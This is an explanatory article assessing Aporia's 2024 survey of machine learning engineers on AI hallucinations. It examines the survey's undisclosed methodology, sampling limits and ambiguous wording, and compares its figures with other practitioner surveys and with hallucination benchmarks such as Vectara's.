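# Aporia's 2024 survey of machine learning engineers on AI hallucinations

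## What did Aporia's survey report?

On 17 January 2024 Aporia, an Israeli start-up that sold software for monitoring AI systems, published a survey of 1,000 machine learning professionals, who build and run software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known finding is that 89% of engineers at companies that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request) said their models show signs of hallucination, which roughly means making things up. Aporia also asked how often engineers run into trouble with their models, what they think about bias and monitoring, and how long their companies spend building monitoring tools.

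Liran Hason founded Aporia in late 2019 and ran it as chief executive. He had been one of the first employees of Adallom, a cloud security company that Microsoft bought in 2015, and led the design of the systems that ran its machine learning models in live use. He then worked on start-up investments at the venture capital firm Vertex Ventures, as he told VentureBeat (2021), and Vertex later co-led Aporia's first funding round. Aporia no longer exists as a separate company. The data analytics firm Coralogix (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had bought Aporia, and Calcalist's *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency* put the price at about $50 million in cash and shares.

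### The terms

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A hallucination is false or made-up output that a model presents as fact. In an example from SiliconANGLE's *Aporia adds protection against AI hallucinations* (2023), someone asks ChatGPT about the record for crossing the English Channel on foot and gets an answer, although nobody can walk across the Channel. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidance on the risks of AI, prefers the word "confabulation". According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the term covers false content that a system presents with confidence. That confidence is a large part of the problem, because users who get a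 fluent wrong answer usually don't know to look elsewhere, as they would after an error message.

A production model is one in live use by a company's staff or customers, as opposed to one still under development. *Understanding Practitioners’ Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) sets out the usual sequence, in which a team trains a system, tests it, and deploys it to real users. The team then monitors it with software that observes its behaviour continuously and raises an alert when something unwanted happens, and engineers respond.

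Hason gave VentureBeat an example of why a model needs monitoring even after it has passed its tests. A lender's supplier of credit histories changed its data format without telling anyone, and the lender's model began to approve and refuse loans on bad grounds. Hason said Aporia's software raised an alert the same day. Without it, he said, the lender would have found out some months later, when borrowers started to default.

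The industry calls this kind of software observability. It records what a live model does and alerts its engineers when something goes wrong. According to Built In's *How Observability Can Help Solve Hallucinations in Your AI Implementation*, the record for a language model should include patterns in its inputs and outputs, its response time, the computing resources it uses and its confidence scores.

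By the time an alert reaches the engineer, though, the customer may already have read the false answer. Guardrails are meant to prevent this. They are software placed between a model and its users to check messages and block or change unacceptable ones. SiliconANGLE reported that Aporia released a product called AI Guardrails on 27 September 2023, at first in limited testing. So when the survey came out less than four months later, Aporia was selling one tool for detecting hallucinations and another for stopping them.

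### The report and its sample

Aporia introduced its full report, "2024 AI & ML Report: Evolution of Models & Solutions", in a blog post on 18 January. The trade site MarTech noted at the time that readers had to register to get the report. Searches now find neither the report nor the post, but Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, briefly describes the post in *Aporia releases its latest market overview* (2024). The fullest account still available is Aporia's press release, which two trade publications, Mission Critical and AIwire, carried with the same wording for the findings. The figures below come from AIwire's reprint, *Aporia Survey Indicates High Frequency of Malfunctions in AI Production Models* (2024).

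Aporia said the 1,000 respondents were based in North America and the United Kingdom and worked at companies with 500 to 7,000 employees, in industries such as finance, healthcare, travel, insurance, software and retail. In its release, Aporia did not state how it found the respondents, when it surveyed them or exactly what it asked.

The survey's limits on company size excluded small start-ups and the very largest technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, which build their own language models. Most respondents responsible for a chatbot were therefore probably running a model that another company had trained, perhaps with their own data or instructions added. Their answers also describe models from around 2023, which were much weaker than today's.

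### How often engineers meet problems

Aporia led with the finding that 93% of machine learning engineers "encounter production model challenges on a daily or weekly basis". The heading above this figure is "Malfunctions are arising", and the sentence after it mentions "issues" and "problems", but the figure itself is for "challenges". That broad term would include a full outage, a slow response, or the lender's changed data format, which had nothing to do with generative AI. The 93% is best read as covering all kinds of trouble with all kinds of production models, so readers can't work out from it how many of those troubles were hallucinations.

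"Daily or weekly" also joins two quite different situations, and here Aporia gave enough detail to pull them apart, or nearly. "From this group", according to the release, 5% have issues two or three times a day and 14% have them once a day. Taken literally, "this group" is the 93%, so the two shares are shares of 930 people. But companies often write such sentences loosely, and Aporia may have copied both percentages straight from a chart of all 1,000 answers. The sum comes out slightly differently in each case:

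| How often problems arise | If the shares are of the 93% | If the shares are of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three times a day | 4.7% of the sample (about 47 people) | 5% (50 people) |
| Once a day | 13.0% (about 130 people) | 14% (140 people) |
| At least weekly, but less than daily | 75.3% (about 753 people) | 74% (740 people) |
| Everyone else | 7% (70 people) | 7% (70 people) |

The ambiguity hardly changes the result. Engineers with daily problems make up about 18% of the sample on the first reading (0.93 × 19% = 17.7%) and 19% on the second. On either reading, about three quarters of the whole sample, or roughly four in five of the engineers in the 93%, have problems every week but not every day.

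This assumes that Aporia didn't leave another daily answer, such as "more than three times a day", out of the release. Including one would raise the daily total. Such an omission seems unlikely, because a company that sells monitoring software had good reason to publish its most alarming figures, and it published 5% and 14%. The weekly group may also be mixed, with some people who have trouble once a week and others who have it four days out of five.

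Most engineers reported some problem with a live model about once a week or slightly more often, and fewer than one in five reported one every day. Software in live use tends to have some problem most weeks, so whether this is bad depends on how serious the problems are. Aporia published no figure for severity.

### What the 89% counts

The hallucination figure covers only machine learning engineers "in companies that use LLMs and generative AI models" (Aporia's examples are chatbots and virtual assistants). Of these, 89% said their models show signs of hallucination. It is unclear how many of the 1,000 respondents were in this group. If 600 were, 89% would be 534 people. The release opens by describing the respondents in general as engineers who work with generative AI, so the group might be the whole sample, and 89% would then be 890 people.

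The wording also describes the engineer's employer rather than the engineer's own job. An engineer who maintains a bank's fraud-detection model would seem to qualify if the bank also runs a chatbot, and it's hard to know which models that engineer had in mind when answering about "their models".

The 89% is the share of engineers who reported that their models show any signs of hallucination. The survey did not measure a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of a model's answers that contain a hallucination on a given test. Suppose one company's chatbot invents something in one reply out of 10,000 and another's does so in one reply out of four. Engineers at both companies could truthfully give the same answer and would count equally toward the 89%, even though the first chatbot might be usable for most purposes and the second would be close to useless.

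The answers of the remaining 11% are hard to interpret. Some may run a model on a task so narrow that it rarely goes wrong. Others may work at companies where nobody checks the output closely enough to notice hallucinations, and a few may have answered that they didn't know, if the questionnaire allowed it.

Aporia's release describes hallucinations as ranging in severity from factual errors to biased and even dangerous content, which is much broader than the usual meaning. *It's time to get serious about AI hallucinations* (Jones, 2024), published in Fortune on the same day, explained the term as confidently giving out inaccurate information as if it were true, and NIST's definition is much the same. NIST treats bias and dangerous content as different risks. The contents list of its guidance, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, has separate entries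 for confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and harmful bias.

Aporia's broad use of "hallucination" was deliberate. When Aporia (2024) announced an expansion of its research lab that March, it gave "discriminatory, untrue or NSFW responses" as examples of hallucinations (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual or otherwise offensive material). This makes some sense for a seller, because a single guardrail product could block all three. But it makes the 89% harder to use, because a chatbot can insult a customer without saying anything false, and a true sentence can be discriminatory.

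If the respondents saw the broad definition before they answered, some of the 89% may have been thinking of bias or offensive language. If they saw no definition, they probably used the ordinary one, and the figure would be closer to what most readers take it to mean, which is that 89% of the engineers had caught their models stating falsehoods. That reading may be right or nearly right, but the published wording also allows a broader one.

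### Bias, observability and the four months

The last three findings have less to do with how models behave than with what engineers want and what their employers spend.

Under the heading "Bias is real", Aporia reported that 83% of respondents prioritise monitoring for bias in their projects. Bias here means a model's tendency to treat some groups of people unfairly, as when a lending model refuses applicants from one neighbourhood more often than their finances would justify. The figure doesn't show how many of these respondents had found bias in a live model. An engineer might report it as a priority because of a past failure, because the law requires monitoring, or because it is an easy statement to agree with in a survey. Plushcap's description of the blog post has 83% "agreeing on" monitoring for bias, which is weaker than prioritising it. This is a third party's paraphrase, but it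 raises the possibility that the original question asked for agreement.

Aporia added that respondents face obstacles: trouble identifying biased data, inadequate monitoring tools, and a poor understanding of the implications of bias. It gave no percentages for these. They are arguably the most useful part of the finding, because better alerts alone won't let a company monitor for bias if it can't tell which of its data is biased.

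Aporia reported that 88% of practitioners called real-time observability crucial and said that without it they are unaware of problems in production. This percentage combines two separate claims. Many engineers would call real-time monitoring crucial because it is faster than waiting for customers to complain, without agreeing that they would otherwise be unaware of problems. Aporia also said that some enterprises use no automated monitoring tools, but didn't say how many.

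If the second claim is true, it affects the 93% figure, because engineers can only report the problems they notice. Those without good monitoring would miss some, so problems at their companies would be more frequent than they reported. In a comparison between companies, the best-monitored models could appear to have the most problems.

Finally, the survey reported that companies spend an average of four months building monitoring tools and dashboards for their production models. The respondents were individual professionals, so this is presumably their estimate of their employers' projects. It isn't clear whether the figure refers to calendar time or total labour. A team of five that takes four months has put in twenty months of labour. Aporia also didn't give the spread around the average, so half the companies might have finished in one month while the other half took seven.

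Aporia wrote that the figure "raises important questions" about whether companies should build such tools in-house. The alternative it had in mind was probably its own platform, which VentureBeat described in 2021 as something a customer could install with a few lines of code.

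## How far can the survey's figures be trusted?

To judge a survey, readers need to know how the researchers carried it out, and Aporia put very little about this in its release.

### What Aporia left out

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US survey researchers, lists the details that anyone who publishes a survey should disclose. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* gives the April 2021 version of the list, which applied when Aporia's survey came out. Researchers should disclose most of these details as soon as they publish, and the last two in the table within 30 days of a request.

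| What AAPOR expects researchers to disclose | What Aporia gave in its release |
|---|---|
| Who sponsored the survey and who carried it out | Aporia's own name, with no mention of a research firm |
| The population | Machine learning professionals in North America and the UK, at companies with 500 to 7,000 employees |
| How they recruited respondents, and any payment | Nothing |
| How they collected answers (web, telephone) | Nothing |
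| Fieldwork dates | Nothing |
| Exact questions and answer options | Nothing |
| Number of respondents | 1,000 |
| Weighting (counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population) | Nothing |
| Checks for careless or fake answers | Nothing |
| Limitations | Nothing |
| Size of any subgroup behind a percentage | Nothing |
| Figures for working out a response rate | Nothing |

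AAPOR does allow a short summary to leave out the method if it refers readers to a full report that includes it. Aporia's release linked to a full report, which may have contained all of these details. That report is no longer available, so the figures now circulate without a description of the method.

Other companies have reported at least some of these details in a few lines. DataRobot (2024), which sells an AI platform and had much the same commercial interest as Aporia, surveyed nearly 700 AI practitioners and named its research partner, F'inn, at the end of its press release. S&P Global (2025), a financial data company, stated that it surveyed 1,006 people online from 21 October to 25 November 2024. Dates would help readers interpret Aporia's survey too, because language models improved quickly during 2023. An engineer who answered in March was probably describing a weaker model than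 one who answered in December.

The most important number missing for the 89% figure is its base, the number of the 1,000 respondents who worked at companies using generative AI. *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), a similar survey of practitioners by the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, gives each percentage as a share of the people who answered that question and warns that the base changes from chart to chart. Aporia gave no such warning, and its labels for the respondents vary. In AIwire's reprint, the sample consists of "ML professionals", the 93% and the 89% are of "ML engineers", the 83% of "respondents" and the 88% of "ML practitioners".

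A data scientist, or a manager who runs a machine learning team, could count as a professional or a practitioner without being an engineer, though the varied wording may only be a copywriter avoiding repetition. If 600 of the 1,000 respondents were engineers in the narrow sense, the 93% would be 558 people instead of 930, and the 89% would cover only those of the 600 whose companies used generative AI.

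### Recruitment and sample size

Machine learning engineers at mid-sized companies are hard to survey well because nobody has a complete list of them to sample at random. Aporia most likely used a commercial panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small payments, or wrote to its own contacts. Survey researchers call both of these opt-in samples. A panel can attract people who falsely claim to be engineers to qualify for the payment. Aporia's contacts would have skewed the sample differently, because many would already have been interested in monitoring, some after problems with their own models.

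Opt-in samples have a poor record even with populations that are easier to survey. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared six online surveys of US adults, three with opt-in samples and three with panels recruited at random. The opt-in samples had about twice the average error. The difference may not be twofold for engineers, but its cause still applies. According to OPRE (2024), a US government research office, it is hard even to define whom an opt-in survey has missed, because there is no list to compare it with.

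A sample of 1,000 sounds large enough to settle the matter. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.89 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. If only 200 of the respondents worked at companies using generative AI, it would be 4.3 points, for a range of roughly 85% to 93%. So if Aporia had drawn its sample at random, the missing base wouldn't matter much, because even 200 people would be enough to show that a large majority said yes.

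However, the formula covers only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) note that election pollsters have concentrated on this kind of error even though other kinds are well known. They propose that polls report a "total margin of error" that also includes errors from other causes, such as who chooses to respond.

A made-up example shows how large such an error can get. Suppose that 73% of all engineers at these companies had seen their models hallucinate, and that these engineers were three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about problems with AI. For every 27 answers from engineers who hadn't seen hallucinations, there would be 73 × 3 = 219 from engineers who had. The survey would then report 219/246, or 89%. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the margin of error but still give 89%. The survey could also underestimate the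 share, because engineers whose models hallucinate may have no time for surveys, and some won't want to admit to the problem.

Aporia published no margin of error, which was correct if its sample was opt-in. AAPOR's 2021 rules allow a measure of precision for such samples only if researchers describe the statistical model behind it in detail. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) also requires researchers who give no such measure to state that the sample was not random and explain how this may affect their conclusions.

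### From a share of engineers to a rate of errors

The 89% is a share of engineers, so even a perfect sample would not make it a hallucination rate, though it is easy to read it as one. Jones quoted measured rates of 3% to 27% for popular models, then wrote that according to the survey the problem "may be even more widespread", which compares a share of answers with a share of people. Mission Critical presented the figure as a share of models in its headline, *New AI report exposes hallucinations in majority of generative models*. The survey doesn't support that either, because one engineer may look after ten models of which only one hallucinates, and several engineers may look after the same model.

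The share of engineers who have seen a hallucination can be much higher than the share of answers that contain one. Suppose that 3% of a model's answers contain a hallucination, that the errors are independent of each other, and that engineers notice every one. The chance of seeing at least one hallucination in *n* answers is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for ten answers and 78% for fifty. If engineers each read 73 answers, about 89% of them would see a hallucination.

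The same sum works for other rates:

| Hallucination rate | Answers an engineer must read for an 89% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 25% (one answer in 4) | 8 |
| 3% | 73 |
| 0.1% (one in 1,000) | about 2,200 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | about 22,000 |

A customer service chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day would reach 22,000 in about three weeks. No engineer would read them all, but engineers can learn of hallucinations from customer complaints and from monitoring software that flags suspicious answers. A high share of engineers reporting hallucinations is therefore compatible with almost any hallucination rate.

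The assumptions are generous, and relaxing them raises the number of answers needed. Engineers who catch only one hallucination in ten would need about 735 answers at the 3% rate instead of 73, though a chatbot in daily use produces that many quickly. Errors also aren't independent. A model that gets a company's returns policy wrong will tend to get it wrong for every customer who asks, so an engineer may see the same mistake many times or not at all.

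The calculation takes "show signs of hallucination" to mean that the engineer has seen at least one hallucination. Some respondents may have taken it to mean that their models hallucinate often enough to be a nuisance. If most did, the 89% is evidence of a more serious problem than the calculation suggests, but readers can't tell without the exact question.

### What the questions may have been like

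AAPOR's *Question Wording*, a short guide to common faults in survey questions, describes the double-barrelled question, which asks about two things but allows only one answer. AAPOR's example is "Did you vote in the 2004 and 2006 elections?", where someone who voted in only one of them might answer yes. Aporia's 88%, which is attached to two claims about observability, seems to come from such a question. But Aporia may have asked two sound questions and merged the results only in the release. In that case, the 88% belongs to just one of them, and readers can't tell which.

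Answer options can also skew results. AAPOR gives "all the time, most of the time, never" as an example of an unbalanced set, because it pushes people towards one side. An engineer whose chatbot had invented something twice in a year would have no accurate answer to choose from that set. Agree-or-disagree questions can skew results too, because some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* documents this effect for political beliefs. The same tendency could well have raised Aporia's 83% figure for prioritising bias monitoring, if Aporia asked the question in that form.

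The order of questions can have a larger effect than either. AAPOR describes a survey for the tobacco industry about Dan Morales, the attorney general of Texas, who was considering a lawsuit against the industry. At first, 42% of respondents said that Morales deserved re-election. When the interviewers asked again after reading out statements that highlighted and sometimes distorted his positions, support fell to 21%.

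Nothing suggests that Aporia did anything so crude, but the order of its questions may have affected the answers. Its release covers malfunctions and hallucinations before the value of observability, which would also be a natural order for a questionnaire. Engineers who had just spent a few minutes recalling their models' failures would probably rate monitoring more highly than engineers who were asked about it first.

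### A word that experts use differently

Even a carefully worded question would have been ambiguous, because researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 papers on the subject from natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, and found that only 44 defined the term. The literature contained 31 ways of conceiving hallucination, which combine eight attributes such as contradicting the source text, conflicting with facts about the world, or making no sense. Bias and danger are not among the eight, so Aporia's use of the word was broad even by the field's standards.

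One disagreement is over what to check an answer against. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 evaluations in which people judged whether a model's output contained hallucinations. In most, researchers compared the output with the text the model was working from. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the output was compared with.

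The choice of test can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers from an out-of-date refund policy. If it repeats the policy accurately, the customer gets a false answer, but by the first test the chatbot hasn't hallucinated, because the answer matches its source. If it adds a true fact about consumer law that isn't in the policy, it has hallucinated by the first test but not by the second. Two of Aporia's respondents could therefore have watched the same chatbot and reported different things.

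A loose definition of hallucination would be a serious problem for a hallucination rate, because every borderline answer changes the number. It matters less for the 89% of engineers who reported hallucinations, since a single clear example, such as an invented court case or product feature, would count under nearly any definition. A stricter definition would probably have lowered the figure only a little.

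Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also ran a survey, with 171 usable responses, that shows what Aporia could have asked. They defined hallucinated content for respondents as content that is factually incorrect or unrelated to the input, and offered a five-point scale from "never" to "very frequently". About 47% chose "occasionally" and 29% "frequently". A yes-or-no question would not have distinguished these two groups. They also published all their questions and described how they recruited people, through emails, social media and 15 randomly chosen US universities. Their sample was still opt-in, and about three quarters of the respondents were academics, so the survey is more useful as an example of method than as a check on Aporia's result.

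Academic researchers often leave out details of their methods too. Schmidtová and colleagues checked 64 evaluations for ten key details, such as the guidelines and the number of judges, and found all ten in only 8 of them.

### Aporia's interest in the answers

Aporia's survey is vendor research, meaning that the company paid for and published it while selling a remedy for the problem studied. Three of the five findings (on bias monitoring, observability and the four months) lead more or less directly to buying a monitoring product, and the other two describe problems such a product is supposed to catch. In the release, Aporia argued for such products in the same sentence as the 93% figure, which it said emphasised "the critical need for robust monitoring and control tools".

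A commercial motive doesn't make an answer false. Companies that sell to engineers have good reason not to publish figures that engineers would find ridiculous, and they can often reach people whom university researchers can't. Aporia had 1,000 respondents from companies that run these models, while only about 21% of the respondents to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, or roughly 35 people, worked in industry. There would be far fewer such surveys if independent researchers had to do them all.

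The motive more likely affected what Aporia asked and which results it chose to publish. A company in its position had little reason to ask how many hallucinations did no harm, or how many teams were happy with monitoring tools they had built themselves. If it did ask and the answers were dull, it had little reason to put them in a press release. AAPOR's rules wouldn't have prevented this, because they require researchers to disclose the wording only of questions whose results they publish, plus anything earlier in the questionnaire that might have influenced the answers.

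The 88% and four-month figures are hard to accept without seeing the questions, since both depend heavily on wording and both support the case for buying Aporia's product. The 89% figure depends less on Aporia's good faith. Aporia certainly wanted a high number, but an honest survey would probably have found one too among engineers who had each read a few hundred answers from a 2023 chatbot.

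## Do other surveys and tests agree with it?

Other evidence supports Aporia's broad findings that live models often go wrong, that engineers find monitoring difficult and want better tools for it, and that language models hallucinate. But it doesn't support the claim that 93% of engineers have trouble at least weekly, and little of it can be compared with Aporia's figures for bias or its four-month figure. None of the surveys below asked Aporia's exact questions, so every comparison is rough.

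### How often live models go wrong

The closest independent check on the 93% is *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries by researchers at Monash and Deakin universities in Australia. They recruited 63 unpaid respondents through LinkedIn and X, and the other 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Paid respondents might exaggerate their experience or rush, so the researchers asked them four extra questions as a check and threw out two people's answers.

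Of the 91, 70% had encountered a problem with a live system at some point. This is hard to reconcile with Aporia's figure of 93%, which should be lower because it counts only engineers who have problems at least once a week. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a random sample of 91 would be about 9 points.

Differences between the samples might explain some of the gap. Only 24% of the Australian researchers' 91 respondents were machine learning engineers, and others, such as project managers, may hear of fewer problems. More than half lived in Pakistan or Australia, whereas Aporia surveyed people in North America and the UK. But much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since Aporia asked broadly about "challenges" and the Australian researchers asked specifically about problems in running systems.

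They also asked what had gone wrong. Of the problems people described, 38% were poor or incorrect output, 25% were slow responses, 14% were infrastructure trouble such as crashes at peak times, 11% were security or privacy violations, and 8% were unfairness. The 38% included hallucinations and older problems such as drift, in which live data gradually diverges from the data the model learned from. So hallucinations were at most 38% of the problems and probably well below that, though the study covered all kinds of machine learning, not just chatbots.

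### Whether engineers need more monitoring

Aporia's claim that engineers value monitoring has better support. In *The State of Production ML in 2024*, a survey by the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, respondents could pick several production challenges from a list. Monitoring and observability was the most common choice at 45%, ahead of gaps in tooling at 33%. The institute received 177 submissions, but between 81 and 170 people answered each question, so the 45% could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 people.

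The 45% figure doesn't contradict Aporia's finding that 88% called real-time observability crucial, because a team with good monitoring might well call it crucial without listing it as a challenge.

Aporia also said that engineers without observability are unaware of problems. The study of 91 practitioners allows a rough test of this, because it recorded both whether people monitored their systems and whether they had met problems. About 75% of those who monitored had met problems (58% of the whole sample, out of 77%), compared with about 48% of those who didn't (10% out of 21%). This difference weakly supports Aporia's claim, since we would expect teams that don't monitor to miss some problems. But it could also arise if teams start monitoring after a bad failure, and the group that didn't monitor was only about 19 people.

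Aporia's vaguer remark that some enterprises use no automated monitoring tools is almost certainly true. Of the 91 practitioners, 23% didn't monitor at all, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on users to report problems.

The same study's findings about what happens after a company starts monitoring are more awkward for Aporia. The researchers asked people who monitored their systems what was difficult about it, and 34% of the sample, or about 31 people, answered. The largest group of complaints (40%) was about added work and cost. Engineers had to learn the tools, adapt them by hand and pay to store large amounts of data. Some also had alert fatigue, where a tool raises so many false alarms that people struggle to keep up with them or no longer take them seriously. Another 31% of complaints were about setting up the tools, for example choosing the threshold for an alert, and 21% were about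 connecting them to existing systems.

Buying a platform might reduce some of this work, but someone still has to choose the thresholds and read the alerts. Aporia didn't mention that work in its press release.

### Other vendors' surveys

Other companies have also found demand for the kind of product they sell. *The Industry Is Ready for Machine Learning Observability At Scale* reports a survey of 945 people by Arize AI, which sells observability software. The survey ran from 10 November to 31 December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the results cover only the data scientists and machine learning engineers, who made up 39% of the sample, or about 367 people. Of these, 84% said that the time it takes to detect and diagnose problems was an issue for their team at least some of the time. Arize's first recommendation was to adopt an observability platform, and on the last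 page it invites readers to request a demonstration of its platform.

Arize disclosed more about its method than Aporia did in its release. It gave the survey's dates and said it advertised the survey in trade publications, newsletters and online communities, with prize draws for gift cards and a guided meditation session. It also acknowledged that selection bias might have affected the results.

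Arize, a vendor, found that 26% of practitioners took a week or more to detect and fix a problem with a live model. Among the 91 practitioners in the independent study, the share was 16%. The comparison is rough, but the gap isn't surprisingly large given the different years and samples.

Vellum surveyed more than 1,250 AI developers for a report it published in January 2025. It found that 57% of developers evaluated their models and that three quarters did so manually. Vellum, which sells tools for building, testing and monitoring AI applications, including automated evaluation, called this a "stark missed opportunity" to automate the work.

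The pattern recurs with Arize in 2021, Aporia in 2024 and Vellum in 2025. The institute and the Australian researchers found the same need, so the pattern doesn't mean that the vendors invented it. The vendors and the researchers differed mainly in what else they asked. The Australian researchers gave practitioners a chance to complain about monitoring itself, and such complaints are missing from the main findings that all three vendors published.

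### Bias and the four months

No other survey has a figure that is closely comparable to Aporia's 83% for prioritising bias monitoring. When the Australian researchers asked people which aspects of a system they prioritised for monitoring, fairness and bias received 8% of the choices and model performance received 12%. But each person could make several choices, so the share of people who chose fairness and bias may be much larger than 8%. The researchers also found that few participants actually monitored for fairness, which suggests that fewer than 83% of companies monitor for bias, even if Aporia's figure is right about what engineers want.

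Arize's survey gives some support to Aporia's point about obstacles, although Arize is also a vendor. About 80% of the practitioners it surveyed said they at least sometimes lacked access to the protected data they needed to find the source of a bias. Companies often keep this data, which covers characteristics such as race or sex, from their engineers for legal reasons.

The institute's survey confirms that many companies build their own monitoring tools, but not the claim that they spend four months doing so. Among people who answered its question about monitoring tools, 52% used one built in-house, and 19% used the most popular packaged tool.

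Four months on a dashboard looks long next to another of the institute's results, that 62% of respondents said they get a model into production in under three months. But a company can use one monitoring system for many models, and 59% of the respondents had ten or more in production. The four-month figure could therefore be right, though none of these results test it.

### Hallucinations and the harm they do

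In Vellum's survey, 57% of developers named hallucinations as the biggest challenge facing the industry. They were giving an opinion about the industry, not reporting on their own models, so the result can't confirm Aporia's 89%. Only just over a quarter of them had an enterprise application in live use. The survey does show that hallucinations still worried developers a year after Aporia's survey.

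The consulting firm McKinsey asked about harm instead in *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024). Nearly a quarter of respondents said their organisations had suffered negative consequences from generative AI's inaccuracy, and 44% reported at least one negative consequence of any kind. McKinsey surveyed 1,363 people in various jobs and industries from 22 February to 5 March 2024, and 878 of them worked at organisations that regularly used generative AI. TIME's *Keeping Chatbots in Check* (2024) cited the figure when it presented Aporia's Guardrails as one of the year's best inventions.

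McKinsey's newest figure for harm from inaccuracy is 30%, as reported in IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. It comes from a survey of 1,993 people run from 25 June to 29 July 2025 (McKinsey, *AI at work but not at scale*). The apparent rise from 2024 is hard to interpret because the 2025 figure covers AI in general and the 2024 figure covered only generative AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), on McKinsey's next survey, reported which risks companies were trying to reduce but not how many companies had suffered harm.

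A survey with a stricter definition of harm produced a much lower figure. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey run with McKinsey. Only 8% of organisations in it reported an AI incident in 2025, where an incident means serious harm, such as an injury, a breach of legal obligations or damage to property. A chatbot's wrong answer that only wasted a customer's time would be unlikely to count, but the company might well call it a negative consequence. In the same survey, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk.

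These figures are compatible with Aporia's 89%. An engineer may see a hallucination in testing or in a log and fix the cause before it does any damage, and McKinsey's respondents, many of them managers, may never hear about it. But the figures are evidence against taking the 89% to mean that nine in ten companies were in serious trouble, because the share that reported any harm from inaccuracy at the time of Aporia's survey was closer to one in four.

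### Measured hallucination rates

The range of 3% to 27% that Fortune quoted alongside Aporia's survey came from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software to businesses and publishes a ranking of models. In its test, a model summarises a document, and a second program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks the summary for statements that the document doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the ranking, which Vectara has kept since 2023.

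Stanford HAI presents Vectara's recent results alongside those from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without a document to consult.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, 2023 | Summaries with unsupported statements | Popular models of the time | 3% to 27% |
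| Vectara, 2026 | The same, with harder documents | The 15 with the lowest rates | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2026 | Wrong answers, as a share of the questions a model failed to get right | 26 leading models | 22% to 94% |

Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of the calculation and measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, so the 94% doesn't mean that a model was wrong 94% of the time. Suppose a model gets 3,000 of the 6,000 questions right, gets 2,700 wrong and declines to answer 300. Its hallucination rate is 2,700/3,000, or 90%, although it got only 45% of the questions wrong. A model that knew just as much but declined more often would have a much lower rate.

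Vectara's test is also easier in one respect, because the document contains everything the model needs. Small models can do well on it, and none of the 15 models with the lowest hallucination rates came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Low rates like Vectara's are sensitive to mistakes by the checking program. If 2 summaries in 100 contain a hallucination, and the program catches both but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, the measured rate is about 4%, roughly twice the true rate.

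Even Vectara's own results are hard to compare over time. The 2023 range runs from the best popular model to the worst, while the 2026 range covers only the top of the ranking. The top models' rates were lower a year earlier, at 1.3% to 2.9%. The increase may not mean that models got worse, because the ranking now covers different models, as Stanford HAI points out, and Vectara has moved to a larger and harder set of documents.

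Vectara's test is probably the closer match for a company chatbot. Many such chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Tamber and colleagues note that models given documents this way still often add unsupported statements or contradict the documents. But when a customer asks about something the documents don't cover, the chatbot is in much the same position as a model taking AA-Omniscience, so it matters whether it declines to answer instead of guessing.

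Neither test measured the products that Aporia's respondents looked after, so neither can confirm the 89% directly, but they do make it believable. In 2023, even the best model Vectara tested hallucinated in about 3% of its summaries when given the source text. The lowest rate in the 2026 results was 1.8%. At that rate, an engineer who read 122 answers and noticed every error would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

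## How did Hason and the press use the figures?

Hason used the survey in the press release to argue that companies need observability tools. He made the same argument in later articles and interviews, but with other evidence. The press kept citing the 89% figure for longer than he did, and several writers changed its meaning slightly as they repeated it.

### Hason's statement in the release

In the statement, which AIwire reprinted, Hason said the report showed "a clear consensus amongst the industry" that companies are deploying AI products quickly and will face consequences if they don't monitor them. He said the technology's problems "can be fixed", but that companies need "the correct observability tools" to give themselves and their customers a product "free of hallucinations and bias".

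The survey supports Hason's account of what engineers reported much better than it supports Hason's conclusion about what companies should buy. Many engineers reported problems, and "consensus" is a fair word for the 88% who called real-time observability crucial, if Aporia's respondents resembled the rest of the industry. But Aporia published no figures for how quickly companies were deploying AI or for what had happened to companies that didn't monitor it.

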